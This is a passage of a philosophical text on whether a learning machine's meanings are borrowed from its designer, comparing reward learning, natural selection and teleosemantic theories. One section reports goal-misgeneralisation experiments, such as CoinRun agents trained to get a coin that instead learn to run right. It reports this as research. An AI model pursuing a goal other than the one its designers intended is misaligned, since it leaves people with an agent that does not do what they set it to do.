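Taddeo and Floridi move quickly from the fact that a programmer chose the rewards to the conclusion that the meaning came from outside. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

1. CLARION's states get whatever content they have through learning from rewards.
2. A programmer chose the rule that assigns the rewards.
3. She chose it for a purpose, and her purpose has content.
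4. If somebody chooses a learner's rewards for a purpose, that purpose is part of what fixes the content that the learner acquires from them.
5. So the programmer's purpose is part of what fixes the content of CLARION's states.
6. An explanation of content that relies on somebody's purpose brings in meaning from outside.
7. So CLARION doesn't meet the condition.

The first three premises are easy to accept, and the sixth follows from the condition itself. The fourth is much less obvious.

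Suppose a red lamp is in the last cell of the corridor. One programmer wants the robot to find the lamp, so her rule gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cell with the lamp in it. Another wants the robot to get to the end of the corridor, so his rule gives a reward of 1 for reaching the last cell. As long as the lamp stays where it is, both rules give the same rewards at the same moments. If the two robots also make the same moves, their tables contain the same numbers. According to premise 4, one robot may have a state about the lamp and the other a state about the end of the corridor, although the robots have identical circuits and have been through the same events.

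The programmers did write different lines of code. But neither robot has access to the code, only to the number it produces.

Or suppose the first programmer types −1 by mistake and goes home. Her robot learns to avoid the last cell. Her purpose hasn't changed, but the robot has learned something different because the number is different.

A defender of premise 4 could point out that if the person who set the reward had wanted something else, she would have written another rule and the robot would have learned something else. That is true, but it shows only that the robot's content depends on her causally, as the man's thought depended on the friend who nudged him to look up at the hawk. Her purpose affects the robot's content through *R*, and a typing error that produced the same *R* would have had the same effect. An explanation of that content can therefore mention *R* without mentioning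 her purpose. Similarly, a recipe for cake can't list cake as an ingredient, but it can call for an oven, even though whoever designed the oven had cakes in mind.

A better defence is that the rewards don't settle whether the robot's state means *lamp* or *end of the corridor*, so something else must, and the programmer's purpose could. This is the argument by elimination that came up with the parent and the fox. It has extra support when the learner is a machine, because perhaps every part of a machine gets its function from the people who made it, as the metal strip in a thermostat does. But nobody chooses the states that a learning program ends up with, and its programmer may never find out which they are.

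### The coin and the wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment much like the corridor one, with a coin instead of a lamp. They present their results as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

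Their agent played CoinRun, a simple video game that other researchers introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin. The only reward is for collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues set this reward at 10 and trained a neural network on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps. In all those levels the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place it could reach.

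The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and reaching the end had always happened together, and the agent had learned something closer to reaching the end.

It is harder to say how thoroughly the agent ignored the coin, because an agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels, where it got the coin in 59.13 per cent. A program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and they describe one level where it jumped against the right-hand wall for ever with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and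 colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

Even "reach the end of the level" was a slightly wrong description of what the network had learned to do. The network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Apparently the actor had learned to go right, not to reach the wall that the critic had learned to value.

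When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure in an independent replication. It also reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere.

Armstrong and colleagues tried another remedy, their company's own algorithm. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and formed two hypotheses about what had earned it rewards in training, which amounted to going right and getting the coin. It could then show a person one picture for each, and the person picked the coin. After further training on its own estimate of that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. A version that received no answer and aimed at both goals got it in 65.42 per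 cent. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for outsiders to check. But the people in charge wanted the agent to get the coin in both versions, and their wish made a difference when a person conveyed it to the agent by choosing between two pictures.

Since the experiments of 2021, work has moved from showing that such failures occur to preventing and predicting them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which is about prevention, includes a check that agents that do badly on the intended goal have not simply become incompetent. These agents could still score on a substitute goal that nobody had used to train them.

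In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal, and the other 96 went through a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. The training did not specify which of two unfamiliar objects an agent should prefer, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73 per cent of those pairs.

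Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage lasted through the second. The researchers had rewarded agents for reaching red crosses, without favouring shape over colour, so the preference for shape didn't come from the goal they had set. Agents can also prefer colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts such preferences from the objects an agent trained on and the order in which it met them, without using information about what anybody hoped the agent would learn.

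### Was the agent wrong about the coin?

In CoinRun, the designers meant the agent to get the coin, but it went to the right instead. This may seem to show that a designer's intention does not determine what a learner's states are about.

This conclusion is premature, because someone who believes premise 4 can say that the state that drives the agent to the right means *coin*, and that in the test levels the agent is mistaken about where the coin is. Similarly, a man who always keeps his keys in the hall may walk past them on the kitchen table and go on searching the hall. The agent's movements alone don't rule out such a mistake, just as the child's reaction to the fox didn't settle whether her state meant *dog*.

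But the man's behaviour would change if he noticed the keys. Even with the coin in full view, the critic's estimates stay the same and the actor keeps jumping at the wall. If the agent is making a mistake, it has no way of discovering it in those levels. And if the designers' intention does make the agent's state mean *coin*, that meaning doesn't help to explain or predict anything the agent does. This doesn't refute the description, because a stopped watch also shows a time that doesn't explain the position of its hands.

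It is also unclear whose intention would count. CoinRun's creators wanted agents to collect the coin. Langosco and colleagues kept the coin in its usual place during training to show that an agent could learn to pursue something else. It would be odd if agents trained on such levels had states about coins in 2018 but about something else in 2021 just because the experimenters had different aims.

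CoinRun illustrates what is wrong with premise 4, but it is evidence about goals more than about content. It shows that a designer can want a learner to pursue the coin, and even reward nothing except the coin, and still get a learner that pursues something else. It doesn't show that the learner's states are about anything in their own right. Langosco and colleagues say only that the agent "appears to optimize" a different reward. They propose to call behaviour goal-directed when some goal predicts it better than a fixed table of reactions does. In a separate test on a grid, using routes built for the purpose, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a route to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a route that mostly wandered at random. This is a reasonable test of whether attributing a goal is useful, but someone who thinks all machine content is derived could accept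 all of these results.

### A solution without a purpose

Two years after their review, Taddeo and Floridi offered their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, which was supposed to meet their condition. "Praxical" refers to knowledge that an agent gains by acting. They try to avoid the trouble with CLARION by leaving out goals. In their account, a symbol's first meaning is the internal state that goes with an action, whatever the action was for and whether or not it succeeded.

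Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot made of two machines. The first moves about a laboratory and senses light and dark, and each kind of action or perception puts it in a particular internal state. The second has no direct contact with the laboratory. It reads the first machine's states, but less finely, so that "turn left by 32 degrees" might register only as "turn left". It then takes an unused symbol from a stock, pairs it with the state and stores the pair. When a similar state recurs, it finds the stored pair and uses the same symbol. Because the second machine can't distinguish similar states, one symbol covers a class of actions. Taddeo and Floridi argue that nothing in this process requires a prior grasp of meaning, because the choice of symbol is arbitrary and the grouping results from the coarseness of the hardware.

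The robot still has to start using its symbols consistently. They use Hebb's rule for this, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which says roughly that a connection between two nerve cells gets stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. Early versions of the robot would pair states and symbols haphazardly. If one pair happened to come up more often than the others, the rule would strengthen it, making it come up even more often until it was stable.

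Taddeo and Floridi expect the objection that Hebb's rule is itself a bias from outside. They answer with a simulation method called the Evolutionary Local Selection Algorithm (ELSA). Agents live in different parts of an environment and get energy for the features they develop. The amount depends on how good the feature is and how much energy is available nearby, and agents in the same place with the same feature share it. If an area supplies 12 units to agents with stable symbols, three such agents get 4 units each, and twelve get 1 each. In some areas, agents that follow Hebb's rule might get more energy, and they would then spread without a programmer supervising them.

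It is hard to see how this differs from the fitness formula that Taddeo and Floridi objected to in Sun's work. Under a single ranking of the whole population, one kind of agent may take over, whereas sharing energy locally favours agents that live where there is less competition, so several kinds survive. But somebody still has to decide what agents receive energy for. Taddeo and Floridi say that the environment can be regarded as a data structure holding the values assigned to each skill, and in a simulation a programmer writes that data structure. She doesn't intervene once the simulation is running, but the same is true of Sun's system, CLARION, which they describe as left to train on its own.

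Taddeo and Floridi could reply, as they say in their paper, that they need to show only that agents could learn in this way without any outside meaning, not that any agents have done so. We can imagine an environment in which energy happens to favour stable symbols, without anyone having arranged it. The robots there would not owe their meanings to a programmer. But we can also imagine a corridor in which reaching the last cell happens to recharge a robot, again without anyone having arranged it, and a Q-learner there would do exactly the same calculations as before. If the possibility of an unplanned environment is enough to show that the two-machine robot need not owe its meanings to a programmer, it is enough to show the same for CLARION.

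### Critics of the condition

Müller argues that no one can meet the condition, including Floridi and Taddeo, who proposed it. He thinks a system can't have meanings unless it is directed at some goal, since otherwise nothing it does with a symbol would be right or wrong. But Floridi and Taddeo object whenever a rival system has something built in or supplied that makes one result better than another. Müller agrees that such systems break the condition, and he applies the same objection to the two-machine robot. If the robot has goals, it breaks the condition too. If it has none, it is no more an agent than a sunflower, and there is no reason to call its internal states meanings. He also notes that in a later version of the theory the internal states start out as "proto-meanings" and soon become meanings, without explanation.

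Müller's dilemma is convincing as a criticism of how Taddeo and Floridi apply their condition, but less convincing as a proof that nothing could meet it. The condition forbids semantic resources, and Müller himself says that plants and single-celled organisms have goals without having any semantics. If so, a goal is not a semantic resource, and the third part of the condition would allow an agent to start with a goal. Taddeo and Floridi had already suggested that goal-directed behaviour might evolve from chemical mechanisms that involve no meaning, with the sunflower as their example. This gives them an answer to Müller but creates a difficulty for them. If a sunflower can have a goal without breaking the condition, so can CLARION, unless it matters that a person set CLARION's goal, and that takes us back to premise 4.

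The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka makes a different criticism, that the robot's symbols can't misrepresent anything. Suppose its wheels slip while it is turning left, so that it carries straight on. If the first machine goes into the state for going straight, the second machine produces the symbol for going straight. If the first machine goes into the state for turning left, the second produces the symbol for turning left. Either way, the symbol fits the first machine's state, which is all it was supposed to mean. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski argue that misrepresentation is necessary for learning from mistakes. A robot whose symbols are always right can't learn in this way. Bielecka complains that such symbols are of no use to the robot, so that it is unclear why they should be grounded at all.

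Taddeo and Floridi could draw a reply from later in the same paper, where they describe robots that live among three kinds of predator and exchange symbols. The symbols are plainly useful, since a robot that responds wrongly, such as by opening its mouth to feed when it hears the symbol for hiding, is less likely to survive. But they insist that the symbols have their meanings before the robots begin to communicate, and they have to, because otherwise one robot's meaning would depend on another's. So they can't use the predators to explain how the first symbols could be wrong. The second machine might also retrieve the wrong symbol from its memory, which looks like a mistake. But Taddeo and Floridi would then have to explain why it is a mistake and not the start of a new pairing, without mentioning what the symbol is for.

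Leaving out purposes keeps the programmer's purposes out of the robot's meanings, but it also removes the most obvious way for a symbol to be wrong. CLARION, by contrast, can fail, but by a standard that somebody else wrote.

### Borrowed goals and borrowed content

CLARION's goal may be borrowed by that standard, but that doesn't make the content of its thoughts borrowed too. Suppose a woman with no interest in mushrooms gathers chanterelles because a restaurant pays for them. Her goal comes from the restaurant's owner, since she would be looking for morels if he had wanted those. But when she sees a poisonous lookalike and thinks *chanterelle*, she is mistaken because of what is growing in front of her. She would be just as mistaken if the owner had named the wrong mushroom by a slip of the tongue.

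Conversely, the girl in the guessing game may want to win entirely for her own reasons, but the content of her thought comes from the boy.

Unlike the mushroom picker, who could think before she met the owner, a Q-learner starts with nothing. The person who sets its reward therefore has more influence, because the reward determines which differences are worth learning, as it did in Skyrms's game. But this influence also works through the rewards the learner receives. Although the person who set them is a large part of the explanation of why the robot's states are about what they are about, her purpose is not part of what their content consists in. CoinRun suggests that even calling a goal "borrowed" can be an overstatement. The agent's rewards came from its designers, but it learned to go right, which nobody had intended as its goal.

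In 2008, Luc Steels claimed that robots which develop a shared vocabulary had solved the grounding problem. Müller asked to whom their success was a success, since programmers had defined it. He also mentions Ezequiel Di Paolo's view that such machines have no desires because they have no life to lose. A boar that never finds food will starve, but the only consequence for the corridor robot of never reaching the last cell is that its estimates stay at 0.

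Someone who thinks a state can be mistaken only if its owner has something at stake will therefore say that a borrowed goal matters to content. On this view, the programmer's purpose still wouldn't determine what the robot's states are about, but without it the robot couldn't be wrong. To defend this, they would have to explain why hunger counts as the boar's own standard, even though the boar didn't choose its rewards either.

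## Is natural selection a teacher too?

Eating makes a boar more likely to repeat what it has just done, because boars that learned this way left more offspring. An engineer who programs her robot to treat a rise in its battery gauge as a reward seems to do for the robot what evolution did for the boar.

So if a designed reward makes a robot's content derived, either the boar's content and ours are derived too, or natural selection differs from a designer in some way that matters. The example of the lamp in the corridor suggests that the engineer's purpose doesn't fix the robot's content, and anyone who accepts this avoids the dilemma. But many philosophers assume that machines get whatever meaning they have from people, and Dennett used the dilemma against them.

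### A coin tester goes to Panama

Dennett set out his argument in an essay he circulated in draft in 1986. By his account, it grew out of a remark Fodor made while they were discussing Dretske's difficulties with error. Dennett suggested starting with a very simple error, a vending machine accepting a worthless metal slug. Fodor said the case was irrelevant, because a machine like that has only derived intentionality.

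Dennett's machine sells soft drinks in the United States. When somebody inserts a quarter, the coin tester goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some slugs (fake coins) also put the tester into Q. Going into Q for a slug counts as a mistake only because the people who build, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters. Nothing in the tester itself makes it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

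Suppose somebody ships the tester to Panama. Ordinary vending machines can't distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck those coins from the same stock. The tester works exactly as before, but its job is now to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter now counts as a slug.

According to Dennett, what Q means when the first balboa drops in depends on why the tester is there. If the owner of the local soft-drink franchise chose it because it can detect balboas, Q means *balboa* from the first coin. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and Q gets its new meaning only when somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work. The tester and the coin are the same in both cases, and only what people want differs. This is a clear case of constitutive dependence, and Dennett expected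 Fodor, Searle and Dretske to agree with him about it.

He expected them to resist his next example. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. If you install the capsule in a fixed spot, however well chosen, somebody might build a motorway there, so it would be safer to put it inside a giant robot that can move. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to find its own energy, recognise dangers and make its own plans. Other people's robots will compete with it for fuel, so it may need to form alliances. It might take up projects that last a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you.

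If machines have only derived intentionality, this robot's plans and worries are about things only because you built it to protect you. Richard Dawkins similarly described living things as survival machines for their genes. Bodies with brains can react to danger faster than genes can. We can care about things that don't spread our genes, just as the robot can pursue projects that don't keep you safe. Dennett concludes that our intentionality is derived in the same way as the robot's. On his view, a shopping list in your head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper.

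Dennett thinks that genes benefit from natural selection but have no thoughts and don't do the designing. The process itself has no foresight and represents nothing. He regards this as a strength of his view, because the regress of borrowed meanings then ends in something that didn't need a meaning.

### Nothing to pass on

One objection is that natural selection has no thoughts, so it has no meaning to pass on. On Searle's account of speech, words borrow their meaning from a speaker who intends them to express a belief. Natural selection has no beliefs or intentions, so by that standard nobody can borrow meaning from it. We can describe the eye as if somebody had planned it, but that doesn't mean anybody did.

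Fodor agreed with Searle about machines, and he wanted to keep evolution out of the theory of content. His own theory bases a state's content only on what the state depends on now. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau also count him among the critics who think that natural selection can't distinguish properties as finely as a theory of content must. If these critics are right, evolution could not have given a frog's state the precise content *fly* rather than *small dark moving thing*, whether that content was borrowed from evolution or the frog's own.

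Dretske held that thinking begins with learning, so neither an engineer nor evolution can determine what a learner thinks. He distinguished functions that people assign to a thing from natural functions, which don't depend on anybody's purposes. When Dennett described the robot to him, he replied in a letter that a machine could not have original intentionality when it was first built but could acquire it later. The functions of its circuits were assigned by the engineers, however well they foresaw its surroundings. But once the robot's own dealings with the world had shaped some of its states, those states could have natural functions. Dretske applied the same reasoning to animals and denied that there are any innate beliefs.

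Dennett repeated Fodor's complaint that nothing marks the end of the learning period, and added two replies of his own. He pointed out that natural selection is itself a kind of trial and error, spread over generations. A cuckoo chick tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest as soon as it hatches. If a rat's past successes can give one of its states a function, the successes of the chick's ancestors should give a function to whatever guides the rolling. He also argued that Dretske's natural functions are independent of our purposes but still depend on those of "Mother Nature", his name for natural selection, and so are as derived as the coin tester's.

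The comparison with the cuckoo is a good reason not to confine content to what an animal has learned, but it doesn't show that either animal's content is borrowed. In Panama, we can change what the franchise owner wants while keeping the machine and the coin the same. The cuckoo has no owner whose wishes we could change. If its ancestors had grown up in different nests, the state that guides the rolling might have meant something else, but that would be a difference in what happened, not in what anybody thought about it. If the cuckoo's content depends on its ancestors' nests, it does so as thoughts about water depend on the local liquid in Putnam's story.

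Dennett knows that "Mother Nature" is a metaphor, but he thinks it describes something real. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they spread because of the pumping. So there is a reason why animals have hearts, although no one had it in mind. This seems right, but a reason that no one has in mind isn't an intention, and the coin tester got its meaning from intentions.

Dennett also plays down what human designers contribute. Suppose a craftsman tries to make a pocket watch and produces something that is useless as a watch but excellent as a paperweight. Dennett doesn't think the craftsman's intention settles which it is. He recommends looking at what a thing does well, not what its maker said about it. This makes designers and natural selection more alike, but it does so by weakening the claim that a machine's meaning comes from its designer. If your intentions don't settle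 what the sleeping-capsule robot's states mean, then neither its intentionality nor ours is derived in the sense that worried us.

Dennett was mainly arguing against a different belief, that there is always a fact about exactly what somebody means. He imagines people who have a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes, which is methane. They have never come across any similar gas. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, Dennett thinks there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake. He may be right. But as with the child who has never met a fox, a meaning can be unsettled without being borrowed from someone else, and the marsh-dwellers may not have borrowed theirs.

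On the other side of the dilemma, a designer's purpose makes content derived, but natural selection does not, because it has no purposes. This position is consistent, but animal breeding raises a problem for it. Suppose a breeder keeps the puppies that dig most eagerly for truffles, while on an island with little else to eat, only the wild puppies that dig most eagerly for truffles survive. After many generations, two puppies with the same genes are born, one in the kennel and one on the island, and they grow up in similar woods. According to this position, the kennel puppy's thoughts about truffles are partly the breeder's, and the island puppy's are its own. But the breeder affected the kennel puppy only by choosing which dogs had offspring. If she had kept the same puppies because she wanted dogs that look keen, the result would have been the same dog, so it is easier to believe that both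 puppies' thoughts are their own.

### Fitness and reward can come apart

The comparison between evolution and a teacher also assumes that evolution rewards animals for what it selects them for. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether that would be a good arrangement. They separated two measures that are easy to run together. *Fitness* is a score for an agent's whole life, and plays the part of reproductive success. *Reward* is the signal that the agent learns from as it goes along. They then looked for the reward function *r*\* that would give a learning agent the highest fitness on average:

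*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the history of an agent that learns from the reward function *r* in a randomly chosen environment, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history. E is the average over environments and histories, and "arg max" gives the *r* that makes this average largest.

In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contained food, but once the agent opened it, the food escaped unless the agent ate it at the next step. Fitness was the number of meals. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and there was no food in the first 10,000.

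The best reward function for this version gave the agent 0.5 or 0.3 when it had just eaten, depending on whether both boxes were open or only one. A hungry agent usually got −0.05, but it got −0.01 when a box was half open. Opening boxes was therefore slightly better than doing nothing, even when they were empty. The agent spent the hungry half of its life going back and forth between the boxes and opening them, which an outsider might have called playing. When food appeared, the agent had already learned where to go.

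The other experiment produced a more dramatic difference. A simulated bird lived on nine squares that formed three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird couldn't see it without going there. The bird's reward had two parts. One was for having just eaten, and the other was for taking an action that it hadn't recently taken from the same situation. The second part was

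1 − 1/*c*

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last did that. Repeating an action after one step earned nothing, and repeating it after ten steps earned 0.9. The search then looked for the best weights to give the two parts.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
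| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its whole life. It got stuck because it expected food where it had found food before, and the next worm was always somewhere else. The most successful bird's reward had a part for eating and a part for novelty. The eating part gave it up to 0.147 at any step, while the novelty part gave it about 0.89 for an action it hadn't taken for ten steps. This bird ate over 370 times as many worms as the one rewarded only for eating.

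If selection were a teacher, it would be hard to say what it taught this bird. The search measured the bird's fitness by worms, but the bird learned mostly from a reward for novelty. A state that sends it down a neglected corridor might be about worms, if we go by fitness, or about places it hasn't visited lately, if we go by reward. Either way, fitness affected the bird's learning only by determining which reward function it had.

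Nothing in these experiments evolved, because Singh and colleagues chose what counted as fitness and searched through the possible rewards. Someone who objects to fitness formulas that a programmer has written could object to this one too. The results show that when a learner has a short life or a poor model of its world, rewarding something other than fitness can lead to higher fitness than rewarding fitness itself. This fits what psychologists have seen in animals, such as hungry rats that would rather explore a new place than eat, but the results don't show how the rats came to be like that.

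Singh and colleagues also correct the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, which misleadingly shows reward reaching the agent from its environment. An animal's food may be outside it, but the critic that scores its behaviour is in its own brain. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes an experiment in which the value of food depended on the rat's state. Hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested them after they had eaten their fill, they ran more slowly at once, without first having to find out that the food had become less rewarding.

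Only the boar scores its behaviour while it learns, so evolution is unlike a trainer who rewards an animal. But evolution can still be compared with an engineer, who can build a reward circuit into a robot and then leave. The remaining difference is still that the engineer had a purpose and evolution didn't.

### Two sources of new functions

Many philosophers think natural selection helps determine what a thought means, which is a much larger role than just being one of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. On most of these theories, a thing's function is what selection favoured it for. The heart's function is to pump blood because selection favoured hearts for pumping it. A heart that can't pump still has that function,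 so we can call it defective. These philosophers hope to explain mistaken thoughts in the same way.

However, people can think about protons and traffic lights, and recognising these did not help our ancestors reproduce. Millikan explains such thoughts using what she calls derived proper functions, which Garson and Papineau illustrate with her example of a chameleon. Evolution gave the chameleon a mechanism whose function is to match its skin to whatever it is sitting on. When it sits on something yellow, its yellow skin has the function of hiding it against that yellow. Because the skin colour gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, this is true even if no chameleon has ever sat on that shade before. Similarly, evolution may have given us learning mechanisms whose function is to produce states that correspond to whatever is around us. Those states, including thoughts about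 traffic lights, would then have functions too.

These functions are derived only in the sense that they come from other functions. Nobody interprets the chameleon's skin or decides what it is for. In the same way, a person's belief about protons could have a derived proper function and still have original intentionality.

For a machine, though, Millikan's solution may lead back to the designer. A robot's learning program has a function because a programmer wanted it to do something. If the states the robot learns get their functions only from the program's function, those functions still depend on the programmer's purpose. There would be a stronger case that the robot's thoughts have meaning of their own if learning could create functions by itself, whatever produced the learning mechanism.

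Papineau has argued that learning can give thoughts meaning of their own, because learning is itself a process of selection. In his example, a child is encouraged for saying "blue" while pointing at blue things. The tendency to form the belief that leads the child to say "blue" therefore survives, while tendencies that lead to "red" die out. Because the surviving tendency has been useful in the child's own life, it doesn't need to inherit a function.

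The philosopher Kingsbury argued against this proposal in *Learning and Selection* (2008). Four-month-old babies already sort things by colour, long before anyone can encourage them to say the right word. So the encouragement can only teach a child a belief about the word "blue", and children learn words perfectly well without it. Kingsbury's more general objection is that selection requires copying. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones, but the waves are only sorting the rocks, and their hardness isn't *for* anything. Hardness could have a function if rocks had offspring, and hard rocks had more of them because they lasted longer.

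Kingsbury then looks for copying in a gardener who learns to grow tomatoes. The gardener tries two varieties and keeps the better one, tries it in more and less acid soil, keeps the more acid soil, and finally adds nutrients and gets good tomatoes. Her successive hypotheses form something like a family tree, in which each successful hypothesis gives rise to a modified version of itself. But once she finds the hypothesis that works best, she believes it and stops modifying it, so it survives without reproducing. Kingsbury allows that we might count each year's planting as a copy of the last, and that trial-and-error learning may sometimes be selection on those terms. She is firmer that selection doesn't produce the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which most people get from a book without trying out any alternatives.

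She also doesn't think it would help if selection gave functions only to concepts, and beliefs got their functions from the concepts in them. The handle, cog and blade from several broken gadgets could fall together by accident and make something that opened cans. Each part would have its own function, but the whole thing wouldn't be for opening cans.

Much of this damages Papineau's attempt to explain learned beliefs in general, but it does less damage to the claim that trial and error creates functions. Kingsbury grants that a pigeon's learning to peck a button for food looks like selection and may well be selection.

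Garson and Papineau reply that functions can arise without copying, as long as some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do. They imagine a rat among red things, which it can eat, and blue things, which it can't. One of its nerve cells responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third cell that makes the rat feed. Only feeding on red things brings a reward, so the connection from the cell that responds to red survives and the other disappears. The surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding, and when it is active, it represents something edible. (On Neander's version of the theory, it would represent something red.) This process is close to Dretske's recruitment, except that the connections compete with each other.

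They cite research on dopamine, a chemical that certain cells in the midbrain release after an unexpected reward. One plausible idea is that dopamine strengthens only the connections that were active when the animal did something rewarding. They admit that researchers understand this step less well than the release of dopamine.

Garson and Papineau also use competition, like that between the connections, to avoid assigning functions to rocks. They require the members of a population to affect one another's chances, and one rock's erosion usually makes no difference to the next rock. But on some beaches, hard stones grind down the softer ones around them. Garson and Papineau could add that the process must build improvements on earlier improvements, which never happens with stones. They hesitate to insist on this because it might deny a function to the dark wings that spread among Manchester's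 peppered moths in the nineteenth century, so their distinction between selecting and sorting remains incomplete.

Garson and Papineau dispute Millikan's view only in part. They say that in 1984 she accepted, as they do, that shaping by trial and error can create new functions. They also use her derived functions for classical conditioning, where the new connection is not selected for a useful effect. Both routes can give an animal functions that do not come from anyone's intentions, but for a machine, only selection during its own learning seems to do this.

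### A man with no history

Theories that tie content to selection or learning all face a test case from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules there form an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks out and greets Davidson's friends. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Does he think about the friends he is greeting?

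Most people feel that an exact duplicate of a man, created by lightning, must have thoughts. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) explains why history-based theories deny this. Suppose a man has a heart attack just as lightning creates his duplicate, who clutches his chest in the same way. The man's heart is failing at its function, which is to pump blood. On these theories, the thing in the duplicate's chest has no function, because it has no history, so it can't be failing at one. If thoughts also need functions to be right or wrong, the duplicate's brain states can't be either, and so they aren't thoughts.

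The theories disagree about what happens next.

| Theory | When Swampman appears | After some experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor: what the state depends on now | has content | has content |
| Dretske: learning | no content | can acquire it |
| Millikan and Neander: evolved functions | no content | still none |
| Papineau: functions from learning | no content | should acquire it |
| Lalor: feedback from the world | no content | acquires it almost at once |

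Millikan and Neander think that Swampman could only appear to learn, because learning builds on simpler abilities, such as detecting the edges of things, and his versions of these have no evolved functions. On Papineau's account, however, Swampman could acquire learned functions, since the connections in his brain would compete just as the rat's did.

Lalor finds Millikan and Neander too strict. Suppose Lalor is about to brush away a fly when his own duplicate appears in a swamp, and the duplicate's hand starts to move too. The duplicate soon stops if there is no fly in the swamp, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. The fly is then part of the reason the states that control his hand keep controlling it, and Lalor thinks this is enough to make those states about the fly. Lalor compares the duplicate to somebody who gets on a bicycle for the first time and rides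 it perfectly. We would still say she was cycling, even though she had never practised.

A second of feedback probably can't do so much. Without the fly, the duplicate would have stopped waving, but the connections in his brain that made him wave would still have existed. The fly explains why he kept waving but not why he has the ability to wave, and evolution or learning explains such abilities in other creatures. Lalor's case is more convincing after a few weeks, when some of the duplicate's habits have lasted because they worked and others have faded because they didn't.

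Defenders of history-based theories can also deny that Swampman is a problem for them. Papineau compares such a theory to the discovery that water is H2O. The theory is meant to identify what representation in fact is, and our intuitions about an impossible coincidence are poor evidence about that. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves much of Swampman's conversation unexplained.

If Swampman's thoughts have content, he can't have borrowed it, because there is nobody he could have borrowed it from. If they have none, then doing without a teacher doesn't guarantee that a learner's thoughts mean anything. Swampman also helps to separate what evolution contributes to an animal's learning from what the learning itself contributes. His brain would respond to sugar just as Davidson's does, and would strengthen whatever he did to get it, although he has no ancestors who benefited from liking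 sweet things. If he could come to have thoughts about sugar this way, then evolution is only a cause of the boar's thoughts about truffles, since an accident could have supplied the same reward. If he couldn't, the reason is that a signal that merely strengthens behaviour doesn't make anything count as a success.

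## Is success enough for being right or wrong?

Swampman may have no thoughts at all, and the same doubt arises about the boar. When a boar digs and finds nothing, the dig has failed. That doesn't show that something in the boar was mistaken about where the truffles were, since rain can also fail to put out a fire without being wrong about the fire.

Some philosophers think that trial and error is never enough to make a learner's failures count as mistakes, even if no mind sets its rewards. They disagree about what else is needed.

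### The man inside the robot

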